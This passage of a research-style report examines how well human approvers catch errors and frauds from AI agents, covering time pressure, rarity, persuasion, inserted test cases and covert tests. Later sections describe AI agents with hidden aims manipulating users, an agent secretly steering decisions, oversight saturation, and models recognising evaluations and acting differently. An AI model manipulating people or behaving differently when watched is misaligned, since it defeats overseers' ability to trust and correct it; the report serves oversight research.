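| Sensitivity | 2.81 | 1.96 |
| Criterion | −0.24 | −0.05 |

Misses rose by about 9 percentage points and false alarms by 4. The hurried group searched faster, but stopped searching harmless bags after seeing less of each one. Some of the extra misses were probably timeouts, because a bag with no answer counted as harmless. If overdue drafts at the payment company stay on hold, the same pressure would cause delays instead of losses.

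The shorter deadline also made people depend more on habit. Most of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, participants found weapons elsewhere just as often as weapons in that quarter, but with 5 seconds they did 4.8 points worse on the weapons elsewhere. A hurried approver may check the amount, where errors usually are, and skip the supplier's name. A test under time pressure should therefore include errors in unusual places.

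The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure also makes people rely more on automated advice. In the luggage experiment, participants saw the verdict of an automated aid for half of the bags, and the aid was right 85% of the time. The shorter deadline did not make them rely on it more. They had little reason to rely on it, since they were slightly more accurate without it.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested a more accurate aid, a simulated face recognition system that participants knew was right 92.3% of the time. The 129 participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether they belonged to the same person. They then saw the system's answer and could change their own. They did so in 17.7% of trials after 2 seconds and 14.8% after 10 seconds. Part of this difference arose because first answers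 were worse after 2 seconds and so conflicted with the system more often.

The advice nearly removed the effect of the deadline, with final accuracy of 77.6% after 2 seconds of viewing and 79.8% after 10. But participants would have done much better by always accepting the system's verdict. When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced their accuracy by 44% of its initial level after 2 seconds and by 31% after 10. That difference could be due to chance, because the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time.

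Experts show a similar pattern. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone at first and, after a two-week gap, with an AI system's estimate, and had a time limit for half of the images. One way to measure how far each expert relied on the system is

reliance = |final − own first estimate| / (|final − own first estimate| + |final − AI estimate|)

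Reliance is the fraction of the gap between an expert's first estimate and the AI's that the expert closes after seeing the AI's estimate. An expert who first says 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has a reliance of 0.5. Reliance was higher under the time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement about 7% of the time. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the system less. This protects them when the advice is wrong, but the advice improved accuracy overall, so ignoring it also means losing that improvement.

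Raising the stakes may not improve an operator's decisions. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money took 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer to consider an AI system's advice, but they used the advice less appropriately and were less accurate overall. A company that fines approvers for missed frauds may therefore slow their decisions without improving them.

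Testers need to know how long a task normally takes before they can apply time pressure in measured amounts. People usually match two faces in five or six seconds, so the viewing times Hua and colleagues used ranged from comfortable to clearly too short. For an approver who normally takes a minute per draft, testers might compare limits of two minutes, one minute and 30 seconds, using drafts of equal difficulty.

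### Workload and time on task

European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. Buser's doctoral thesis (University of Basel, 2023), *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, suggests that the limit comes from laboratory research on vigilance, in which people watching for a simple signal often perform worse after 15 to 20 minutes. Some psychologists think these people use up a limited supply of attention, and others think monotony makes their minds wander. As baggage screeners work longer, they seem instead to save effort by deciding faster and rejecting fewer bags, which changes their criterion more than their sensitivity.

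Field data suggest that the pace of work matters more than its duration. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez that used records of the fictional threats that airport software shows to screeners. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At a slower pace, it stayed stable.

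Buser and colleagues then tested longer sessions at an international airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. Screeners in the first group could stop when they felt tired, which they did after 35 minutes on average. Their hit rate declined over the session only when the workload was high. (The coefficient printed for this effect has the opposite sign, which is presumably a misprint.) Differences between individual screeners accounted for about 10% of the variation in hit rate, compared with less than 2% for time on task, workload, date and time of day together. If a company compares a busy shift with a quiet one, any difference may therefore come mostly from who was on duty, unless the same people work both.

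Moderate pressure did no measurable harm in a laboratory experiment that Buser also reports. 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and some without. Performance did not fall in either group, though those without breaks felt more stressed. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss organisation behind the experiment, warns that the screeners may have tried harder because they knew they were being tested. Screeners who can maintain their performance for one such session may also be unable to do so several times a day for months.

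*Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, by Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues, analysed about four million decisions by 1,437 airport screeners. False alarms were slightly more common on night and early morning shifts than on standard morning shifts, but hit rates did not differ significantly.

An AI agent can create far more work for a reviewer than an airport queue would. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a program that refers five of a coding agent's actions to a person each day with one that refers 500. It treats the reviewer's attention as limited, so every unnecessary referral leaves less for the ones that matter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point where agents produce more than people can review "oversight saturation", and warns that it can be reached unnoticed long before anything fails. Once this happens, an agent that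 officially needs approval for each action is in practice acting without oversight. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends that firms collect evidence that approvals are genuine before they describe an agent as human-approved.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people who approve one request after another stop reading closely, and that the effects outlast a shift. Because the agent does the underlying work, they say, reviewers also lose practice at it and eventually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. If developers then train the agent on users' approvals, careless approvals reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourages more careless approval. To prevent this, Mitchell and her colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, check related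 actions together, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper's reply is that a search engine offers results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan the user has to keep track of. The paper bases its argument on research into other kinds of automation and on users' own accounts, and it includes no experiment that follows approvers over time. The airport field study gives some reason to doubt a rapid decline, since the hit rate of the screeners with longer sessions rose over the four months. But screeners search every bag themselves, so they keep practising the skill that an approver might lose.

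To check for short-term fatigue, testers can send the approver 20, 40 or 60 drafts an hour on different days and compare the approver's decisions in the first 20 minutes with those in the last 20. They can check for loss of skill by asking the approver every few months to match a set of invoices against the supplier register without the agent's help.

### Rarity

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). A leading explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target.

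*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched images when about half contained a target and when at most 30% did. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. This threshold, called the criterion, was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. Their ability to tell whether a target was present, called sensitivity, did not change reliably. There was no significant difference between professionals and novices, so experience can't be counted on to protect against the effect of rarity.

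The true average shift may be smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which suggests that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In most of the experiments, 2% to 5% of images contained a target, so there is little evidence on events as rare as one fraud in 1,000 payments.

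Telling people after every decision whether they were right made the shift larger by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that a harmless image was harmless, so people learn to expect no target. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead start to count borderline cases as targets. A simulator that displays "correct" after every released payment could therefore make approvers more lenient than they are at work. Summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on them comes from one publication.

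Kunar and colleagues tried to counteract the prevalence effect with false feedback. Volunteers without medical training looked for cancers that appeared in 4% of mammograms. After each block, one group of 20 was told that most people missed 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%, whatever their real results. This group missed fewer cancers than people given no feedback but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell cancers from normal mammograms did not detectably change. When the false feedback covered both kinds of error, false alarms still rose and misses did not fall.

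Other volunteers signed a pledge to do their best, which reduced misses in a search for letters but not in the search for cancers. Explaining the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers. The payment company could tell approvers truthfully what a missed fraud costs, which is fairer than giving them made-up bad scores.

### Why a suite full of attacks overstates the catch rate

About a third of the cases in a test suite may be attacks, as in the online permission game, while at the payment company perhaps one draft in 1,000 might be fraudulent. An approver who can tell attacks from legitimate requests equally well in both settings may still catch a different share of the attacks in each.

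Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of the difference. If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x, the reverse of the function z, then

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Suppose an approver has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 in the test, which gives a hit rate of Φ(1), or 84%, and a false-alarm rate of 16%. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30%, which corresponds to an increase in c of about 0.95 if sensitivity stayed the same. The same increase would change the approver's results as follows.

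| | In the test | At work |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0.95 |
| Bad drafts caught | 84% | 52% |
| Good drafts blocked | 16% | 3% |

These figures are only an illustration. A third of the company's cases would be bad at the start, instead of half, which suggests a smaller shift, but frauds at work are also much rarer than 1%, which suggests a larger one. Some of the shift is sensible, because rejecting 16% of genuine payments would be expensive. With the costs used earlier, €8,000 for a miss and €20 for a needless block, the best c for this approver would be about 0.46, with a catch rate of about 70%. The rest of the drop in the catch rate, from 70% to 52%, would come from being too lenient.

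Telling approvers that bad drafts will be rare is not enough to reproduce the effect of rarity. In Buser's laboratory experiment, the screeners knew whether one bag in two or one in eight would contain a threat, but their criterion kept shifting during the first 20 minutes, so a ten-minute test would have missed much of the change.

In the same experiment, d′ appeared higher when threats were rare. Buser considers a real improvement implausible and blames the assumption of equal spread. A measure that allows for unequal spreads is

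dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

Here s is the spread of impressions from harmless items divided by the spread of impressions from bad items. If the spreads are equal, s is 1 and dₐ equals d′. Buser estimated s at 0.65 by comparing the screeners' results when threats were common and when they were rare. A payment company would have to estimate its own s, since fraudulent invoices may vary in other ways.

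A realistic test of rarity requires many drafts. To include 20 bad drafts at a rate of 2%, testers need 1,000 drafts, or nearly 17 hours at 60 an hour. At one in 1,000, they need 20,000. They can more easily compare rates such as 30%, 10% and 2% across a whole team to see how quickly the criterion rises. For the rates found in actual work, inserted test cases are more practical.

### Persuasion and authority

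A persuasive message can change a decision without hiding any evidence, by making a bad choice seem attractive or making checking seem unnecessary or rude. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people each talked to one of three AI agents about financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. One agent tried to serve the user's interests, another had a hidden aim to influence the user, and the third had the same kind of aim and also used established psychological tactics.

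| Agent | Shifts toward harmful options: financial | Shifts toward harmful options: emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim added about 27 percentage points for financial decisions and 30 for emotional ones. Without the neutral group, someone could mistake all of the 62.3% for the effect of manipulation. The psychological tactics added nothing, perhaps because a capable language model finds persuasive arguments without a list of techniques. Participants were making personal choices with no register to consult, so an approver who can look up the correct account should be harder to mislead, though one who trusts the agent may not look.

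Pressure can also come from a person with authority. In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unknown caller claiming to be a doctor told 22 hospital nurses to give a patient twice the maximum dose on a drug's label. The drug was a harmless substitute, and an observer stopped 21 of the nurses as they were about to obey. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses, most said they would have refused. A tabletop exercise could mislead in the same way, because an approver who says "I would call the director back" may not do so with the director on the line.

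In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with a familiar drug, a doctor whom the nurses knew, and a chance to talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 nurses were ready to comply. Because several things changed at once, it isn't clear which one reduced compliance, but knowledge of the drug and access to colleagues are both plausible reasons. Neither experiment involved AI, and the effects may not be the same size for payments. The student who challenged the AISI agent's malicious code began to doubt himself when a second invented person vouched for the code.

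A test can increase persuasion in steps by attaching different messages to equally difficult drafts. One draft has no message, another has a neutral summary from the agent, a third has a false claim that the supplier confirmed the change, and a fourth has an urgent request from the finance director, who must first agree to the use of their name. Testers should attach the same messages to genuine drafts. If the approver releases more of both the good and the bad drafts, the message has mainly raised the criterion for stopping a draft. If the approver becomes worse at telling them apart, they have probably relied on the message instead of checking the register. Repeating the test with a colleague available would show whether a second opinion helps.

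### A two-by-two test for the payment approver

Pressures often occur together, and their combined effect can exceed the sum of their separate effects. To measure this, the payment company can test four conditions that combine two deadlines with two queue lengths. The approver has either three minutes or 30 seconds per draft, and the screen shows either five or 60 drafts waiting. In the 60-draft queue, a new draft arrives whenever the approver finishes one.

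Every approver works in all four conditions on different days, so differences between people don't distort the comparison. The order of conditions varies from person to person, and four equally difficult sets of drafts rotate among the conditions. Each set has 60 drafts, 12 of them bad. The approvers get no feedback until the end. The results below are invented.

| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
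|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long deadline, light queue | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Long deadline, heavy queue | 75% | 8% | 2.08 | 0.37 |
| Short deadline, light queue | 70% | 15% | 1.56 | 0.26 |
| Short deadline, heavy queue | 45% | 8% | 1.28 | 0.77 |

When the queue is light, shortening the deadline lowers the hit rate by 10 points. Sensitivity falls while the criterion hardly moves, which suggests that approvers no longer have time to find the evidence. The company could allow more time or display the registered account beside the new one.

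With a long deadline, the heavy queue lowers performance by only 5 points. Sensitivity is almost unchanged, but approvers reject drafts slightly less often, perhaps because they want to clear the screen. If they also decide faster than with the light queue, despite having the same three minutes, the company could try hiding the number of waiting drafts.

Under a short deadline, the heavy queue lowers the hit rate by 25 points, which is 20 more than it does without the short deadline. This additional harm when both pressures occur together is called the interaction. A company that tested each pressure separately would have expected a hit rate of about 65% under both, but the actual rate was 45%. Knowing this, it might cap the queue only on days with urgent deadlines.

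One approver's results would be too uncertain to support these conclusions. With 12 bad drafts per condition, one approver's hit rate could easily be 12 points too high or too low by chance. With 20 approvers, the typical error in the team's average would be closer to 3 points. Scoring everything that people finish in an hour can also distort the comparison, because fast workers see more drafts. In Buser's laboratory experiment, the software moved to a new set of images every five minutes and scored only the first 24 in each set, so fast and slow screeners were scored on the same images.

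If all four conditions give similar results, the pressures may have been too weak. An approver who normally decides in 20 seconds would hardly notice a 30-second limit, so the company should measure how long approvers take in their ordinary work before it sets the deadlines.

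## Can operators be tested during their ordinary work?

An organisation can test operators at work by placing known bad items in their ordinary queue and recording which ones they catch. This avoids the weaknesses of a simulator, where operators know that someone is watching and bad items are far more common than usual. Airports have used this method for more than twenty years, so there is good evidence on how many test cases are needed to score an operator fairly. No company has publicly reported using it on the people who review an AI agent's actions.

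### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon to the images of some real passengers' bags, typically between 1% and 4% of them. When a screener suspects a weapon and presses a button, the machine immediately shows whether the software added it. If so, the screener examines the image again without the added weapon, since the bag might also contain a real one. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The machine also displays a message when a screener fails to react to an added weapon in time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

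A screener's score is their hit rate on these fictional weapons. In the EU, a screener whose score falls below a set threshold has to take extra training. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, so an inaccurate score can harm the screener.

### How many inserted cases a score needs

Luck affects a screener's score, because a knife lying flat in a half-empty bag is easier to see than one standing on edge behind a laptop. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, worked out how many images it takes for luck to even out. They analysed 1,199,838 fictional weapons that 728 screeners faced in cabin bags at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The software aimed to add a weapon to 2.9% of images, and the screeners knew about the monitoring.

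Reliability is the share of the variance (a measure of spread) in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. At a reliability of 0.7, 70% of the variance comes from real differences and 30% from chance. Psychologists commonly accept 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions about one person, such as whether to require retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

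Buser and colleagues split each screener's results at random into two halves, both spread evenly over the same six months, and measured how closely the two hit rates agreed across all the screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. Each half contains only half of the test cases, so this agreement understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that, and also predicts the reliability of a longer test:

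r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the existing test, r₂ is the reliability of the new test, and k is how many times longer the new test is. The formula assumes that every case measures the same skill. This was doubtful because the pictures were placed at random on different bags, but the formula's predictions closely matched the measured reliability.

To find out how much longer a test has to be, one can rearrange the formula:

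k = r₂ × (1 − r₁) / (r₁ × (1 − r₂))

At the airport, about 100 cases per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 if the images were hard enough. To reach 0.8, the number of cases must be multiplied by k = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2) = 1.71, which gives about 171 cases per screener. For 0.9, k is (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1) = 3.86, or about 386 cases.

"Hard enough" here means an average hit rate below 90%. The average rose over the four years, and the number of cases needed for a given reliability roughly doubled.

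| Six-month period | Cases for 0.7 | Cases for 0.8 | Cases for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Fifth | 112 | 191 | 429 |
| Eighth | 189 | 324 | 728 |

Measurement error fell during this time, but the differences between screeners fell faster. When nearly everyone catches more than 90% of the weapons, the scores barely distinguish good screeners from excellent ones. In the last period, no screener saw the 728 fictional weapons needed for a score with a reliability of 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend that airports monitor the average detection rate and replace the easiest images as it nears 90%.

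Hofer and Schwaninger had earlier obtained worse results for cabin bags, with a reliability of at most 0.58, compared with more than 0.7 for hold luggage. High hit rates may have caused the same problem in their cabin data. The hold-luggage system also showed complete, prepared images of bags with a weapon inside, so staff could remove unsuitable ones beforehand. But part of the difference from the later study is because Hofer and Schwaninger did not correct for splitting the data. With k = 2, the formula raises 0.58 to 0.73, though this is only approximate because their halves were unequal and they did not count cases per screener. They advised pooling results over a longer period and using a large, representative set of images.

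### An approver with three test drafts a day

Suppose the payment company's approver sees 100 drafts a day and three of them are inserted. If approvers' scores behaved like those of the screeners, the company would have to wait this long:

| Reliability | Inserted drafts | Working days | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 34 | Comparing two groups or two versions of the screen |
| 0.8 | 171 | 57 | Considering retraining for one approver |
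| 0.9 | 386 | 129 | More serious decisions about one approver |

Ranking approvers monthly would be a poor idea. Each approver would see 63 inserted drafts in 21 working days, which gives a reliability of about 0.6, so about 40% of the variance in the ranking would come from luck. Even a reliable ranking can leave a person's hit rate uncertain. For example, an approver who catches 80 of 100 inserted drafts probably has a true hit rate between 71% and 87%.

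The airport's numbers also depend on how much its screeners differed. With an average hit rate of 80%, a reliability of 0.7 after 100 cases implies that the screeners' true hit rates had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If the company's approvers were more alike, with a standard deviation of 3 points, reaching the same reliability would take about 415 inserted drafts, or nearly 140 working days at three a day. The company could insert ten a day, but it would pay for more checks of invented invoices, and approvers would see bad drafts much more often than they occur in real work.

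### Do the scores predict the detection of real weapons?

A reliable score could still measure the wrong skill, such as spotting odd-looking pictures. To check this, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of covert tests, which are staged without telling the operators on duty. At this airport, auditors hid real prohibited items in their baggage and tried to get them through the checkpoint. The researchers analyzed nearly 1,200 attempts involving about 470 screeners, along with each screener's scores from the six months before and after.

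The screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those with higher scores on fictional weapons did better. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 46% higher odds of success, after the researchers adjusted for item type, difficulty, checkpoint and machine. For a screener with a 79% chance of finding the item, that would mean a chance of about 85%. This is good evidence that the scores measure something relevant, but it comes from one airport. In an earlier study, Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the scores and covert test results in one data set and none in another.

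The scores are better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real weapons get through. Screeners caught a larger share of fictional weapons than of real ones, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

The test images may be part of the reason. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. They found such problems in 65% of the images that showed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those that showed it in a bag. A screener who learns to look for these flaws could score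 well on the tests and still miss a real gun.

Covert tests cover more of the checkpoint than projected images do, including hand searches and pat-downs. A screener who presses the button and learns that there is no fictional weapon may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Regular covert tests counter this habit by reminding staff that the object could be real. But they are a poor way to judge individuals, because the screeners in the analysis averaged only about 2.5 covert tests each in four years, compared with more than 1,000 fictional weapons.

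### Does testing also improve detection?

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so inserted cases might help by making targets more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with students, reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like an L. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers then added 50 displays with known answers and told students after each one whether they had been right. With these added, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no false alarms. Showing the extra displays in one block or scattering them among the others made no clear difference.

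The benefit hardly spread to other targets. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every inserted target was the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. The more often a letter appeared in the inserted displays, the more students improved at finding it.

In the third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers inserted most often, and did not examine more of the display overall. This may explain the results above. The fourth experiment compared inserted displays with and without feedback. In the two groups combined, detection of the commonly inserted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and feedback did not reliably change the size of the improvement. Becker and colleagues conclude that inserted cases work mainly by making people expect a particular target.

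Wolfe and colleagues found something similar in searches of simulated baggage. Showing a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find guns that appeared in only 1%, although frequently showing one tool did help when people were looking for any tool. If a company's tests insert only changed account numbers, they may therefore train approvers to check account numbers without improving their detection of duplicate invoices. But Becker and colleagues deliberately used letters that were as different as possible in their experiments. Frauds have more in common, and approvers check fields in a form instead of searching a picture, so practice with one kind of fraud could help more with finding other kinds.

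Another experiment, reported in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), tested whether inserted cases could replace a second reader. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists examine each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The experiment compared this arrangement with one in which a single person made the first examination and spent the time saved on extra images with known targets. The participants were mostly students and the images were simulated. Targets appeared in 4% of the ordinary images, and the extra images raised the overall share to 44%.

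When the targets were letters, there was weak evidence that inserted cases gave better sensitivity (d′) than double reading. When the targets were more realistic simulated tumours, people found more of them with inserted cases, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was about the same. Chen and Howe therefore could not recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Chen and Howe also cite studies in which bursts of common targets did improve the sensitivity of airport screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for cancer.

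A change in the criterion alone could help the payment company, since approvers can become too lenient when bad drafts are rare. Raising the share of bad drafts to 44% would probably make the approver much too strict. A 3% share would have a smaller effect, but none of these experiments shows how much a rate that low would help. The closest evidence comes from airports. According to Becker and colleagues, research by Catchpole and colleagues found that detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners said that it made the work more engaging. The American performance data are secret, so outsiders can't tell which settings work best.

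### Designing test drafts for a payment approver

The company can alter a genuine draft or invent one, much as airports can add a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag or show a prepared image. An altered draft has a real supplier and order history, but the change may conflict with other details, for instance if the agent's note still quotes the old account number. Altering a draft also delays a genuine payment until the original returns to the queue. Staff can check an invented draft carefully beforehand, but approvers may notice that its supplier has never sent an invoice before. Using both kinds makes the tests harder to recognise.

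If an operator releases a test draft, it becomes an instruction to pay, whereas a fictional gun that a screener misses never gets onto the aircraft. A hidden label makes the payment system refuse test items, and the company can also direct these drafts to accounts it owns, so that the money stays within the company if the label fails. Someone should compare the list of test drafts with the bank records every day. The draft must also stay out of the agent's memory, or the agent may later use the false account number in a genuine payment.

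Other AI actions are harder to test safely. If a reviewer approves a deliberately flawed change to a program, the change may go live within minutes and other agents may build on it. An organisation should therefore insert a test case only where it controls a later step that can stop the action. Tests that involve deleting a database or emailing a customer should be run in a simulator.

**False alarms.** The airport software recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. Buser and colleagues therefore had no false-alarm rates and could not calculate d′. The payment company can identify false alarms because it can find out later whether a rejected draft was genuine. It should also insert acceptable drafts that look unusual, as in the simulator.

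**Feedback.** Telling people how they did on inserted bad cases reminds them that bad items exist, whereas constant feedback made people more lenient in the experiments on rarity. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback on inserted cases immediately, especially after a miss, so that the person sees the target. At the payment company, the screen could show the missed account number beside the registered one.

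Feedback after a catch needs more care. If one real draft in 1,000 is fraudulent, and an approver sees 97 real drafts and three bad test drafts a day, about 97% of the bad drafts are tests. An approver who catches one will reasonably assume that it is another test. The company should therefore require the same steps after every catch, such as holding the draft and writing down the evidence, and reveal a test only after the approver has completed them. If the test is an altered draft, the company has to reveal it before anyone phones the real supplier.

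Staff may come to recognise the tests. Over four years at the average rate, a screener at the airport would have seen about 2,760 fictional weapons, drawn from two collections of roughly 1,000 images each. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether hit rates rose because screeners became more skilled or because they remembered the images.

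An approver with three test drafts a day would see about 660 in a year, so each case in a collection of 50 would appear about 13 times. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises organisations to keep such collections secret and rotate them. To find out whether approvers recognise the tests, the company can compare their hit rates on new and reused cases. It can also mix old test drafts with genuine ones and ask approvers to pick out the tests. If they do clearly better than chance, the cases need improving. The company can do all this without hiding the programme, and fair treatment includes telling staff that tests happen.

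**The agent's own mistakes.** Even well-made cases may be easier to catch than the errors an AI agent actually makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a ratio that would reveal this:

(miss rate on the AI's own errors) / (miss rate on errors inserted independently)

If an approver misses 20% of the inserted errors, and a later audit shows that they missed 40% of the agent's own errors, the ratio is 2 and the test score overstates how well they catch the agent's errors. The audit has to include drafts that the approver released, because those contain the missed errors. The article also suggests regularly measuring how many inserted faults reviewers catch without the AI's help, to see whether they are keeping their skills. The article is conceptual and tests neither idea.

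### Covert tests of the payment process

A covert test starts where a fraudster would, rather than with a draft inserted into the approver's queue. A tester sends a false invoice from an invented supplier to the real inbox and might follow it with an impatient phone call. This tests the filter, the agent, the permission rules, the monitor and the approver against the same attack under ordinary conditions. If the approver becomes suspicious, the test also shows whether they know whom to tell and whether the incident team acts.

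The agent writes the payment draft itself, so a label hidden in the invoice may not appear in the draft. The payment system should therefore block payments to the destination account instead of relying on a label. A few people outside the test have to know about it, including the control group, a director and a contact at the bank.

Covert tests produce little data on the approver, because there are few of them and the earlier layers may stop most of the invoices. If the company ran ten tests in a year and stopped eight of the invoices, the true rate at which it stops them could be from about 49% to 94%. One failure can still be very useful if it reveals, for example, that the approver reported the invoice to a mailbox that nobody reads.

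### Has anyone tested AI reviewers this way?

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Apollo Research, proposes inserting test cases into the work of companies that develop the most advanced AI. These companies use thousands of AI agents for their own research, and AI monitors do most of the checking. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and measure how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The report cites as examples airport screening and American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't.

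Apollo Research has planted failures in records of agents' work to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has run, or at least made public, a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The ICO includes "mystery shopping" in its audit toolkit but names no organisation that has tried it.

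The report also suggests planting flawed proposals among the decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model, and counting how many the decision-makers override. It cites an Anthropic trial in which people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure does not measure the agent's influence alone. Pistillo and colleagues add that results from planted flaws are probably too favourable, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

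Testing reviewers during their ordinary work would be difficult because they read so few cases. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. If 3% of those 50 were test cases, the whole team would see only 78 in a year, too few to score even one reviewer reliably. Flaws planted at random among the agents' work would reach people even less often, because AI filters select what people read. Such flaws would test the whole chain of review, but to measure the reviewers' own performance, the company would have to put many more test cases directly into their queue.

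## Do exercises predict and improve performance in real events?

Exercises predict performance in real events only roughly, and drills for staff have improved it less than many organisations expect. Even the best evidence on prediction only compares staged tests with each other. For example, airport screeners who caught more inserted test images also did better in covert tests. The evidence on improvement is stronger because several large organisations have measured whether phishing drills change what their staff do.

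### AI models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That figure alone doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result.

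*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measures whether its models act on the belief that they are being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

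The payment company could estimate how much a clearly artificial test changes its agent's behavior by hiding the same instruction in invoices from an obviously invented supplier and in invoices that look like all the others. If the agent obeyed 2% of the time with the invented supplier and 9% of the time with the realistic invoices, the 9% would better predict its behavior in ordinary work.

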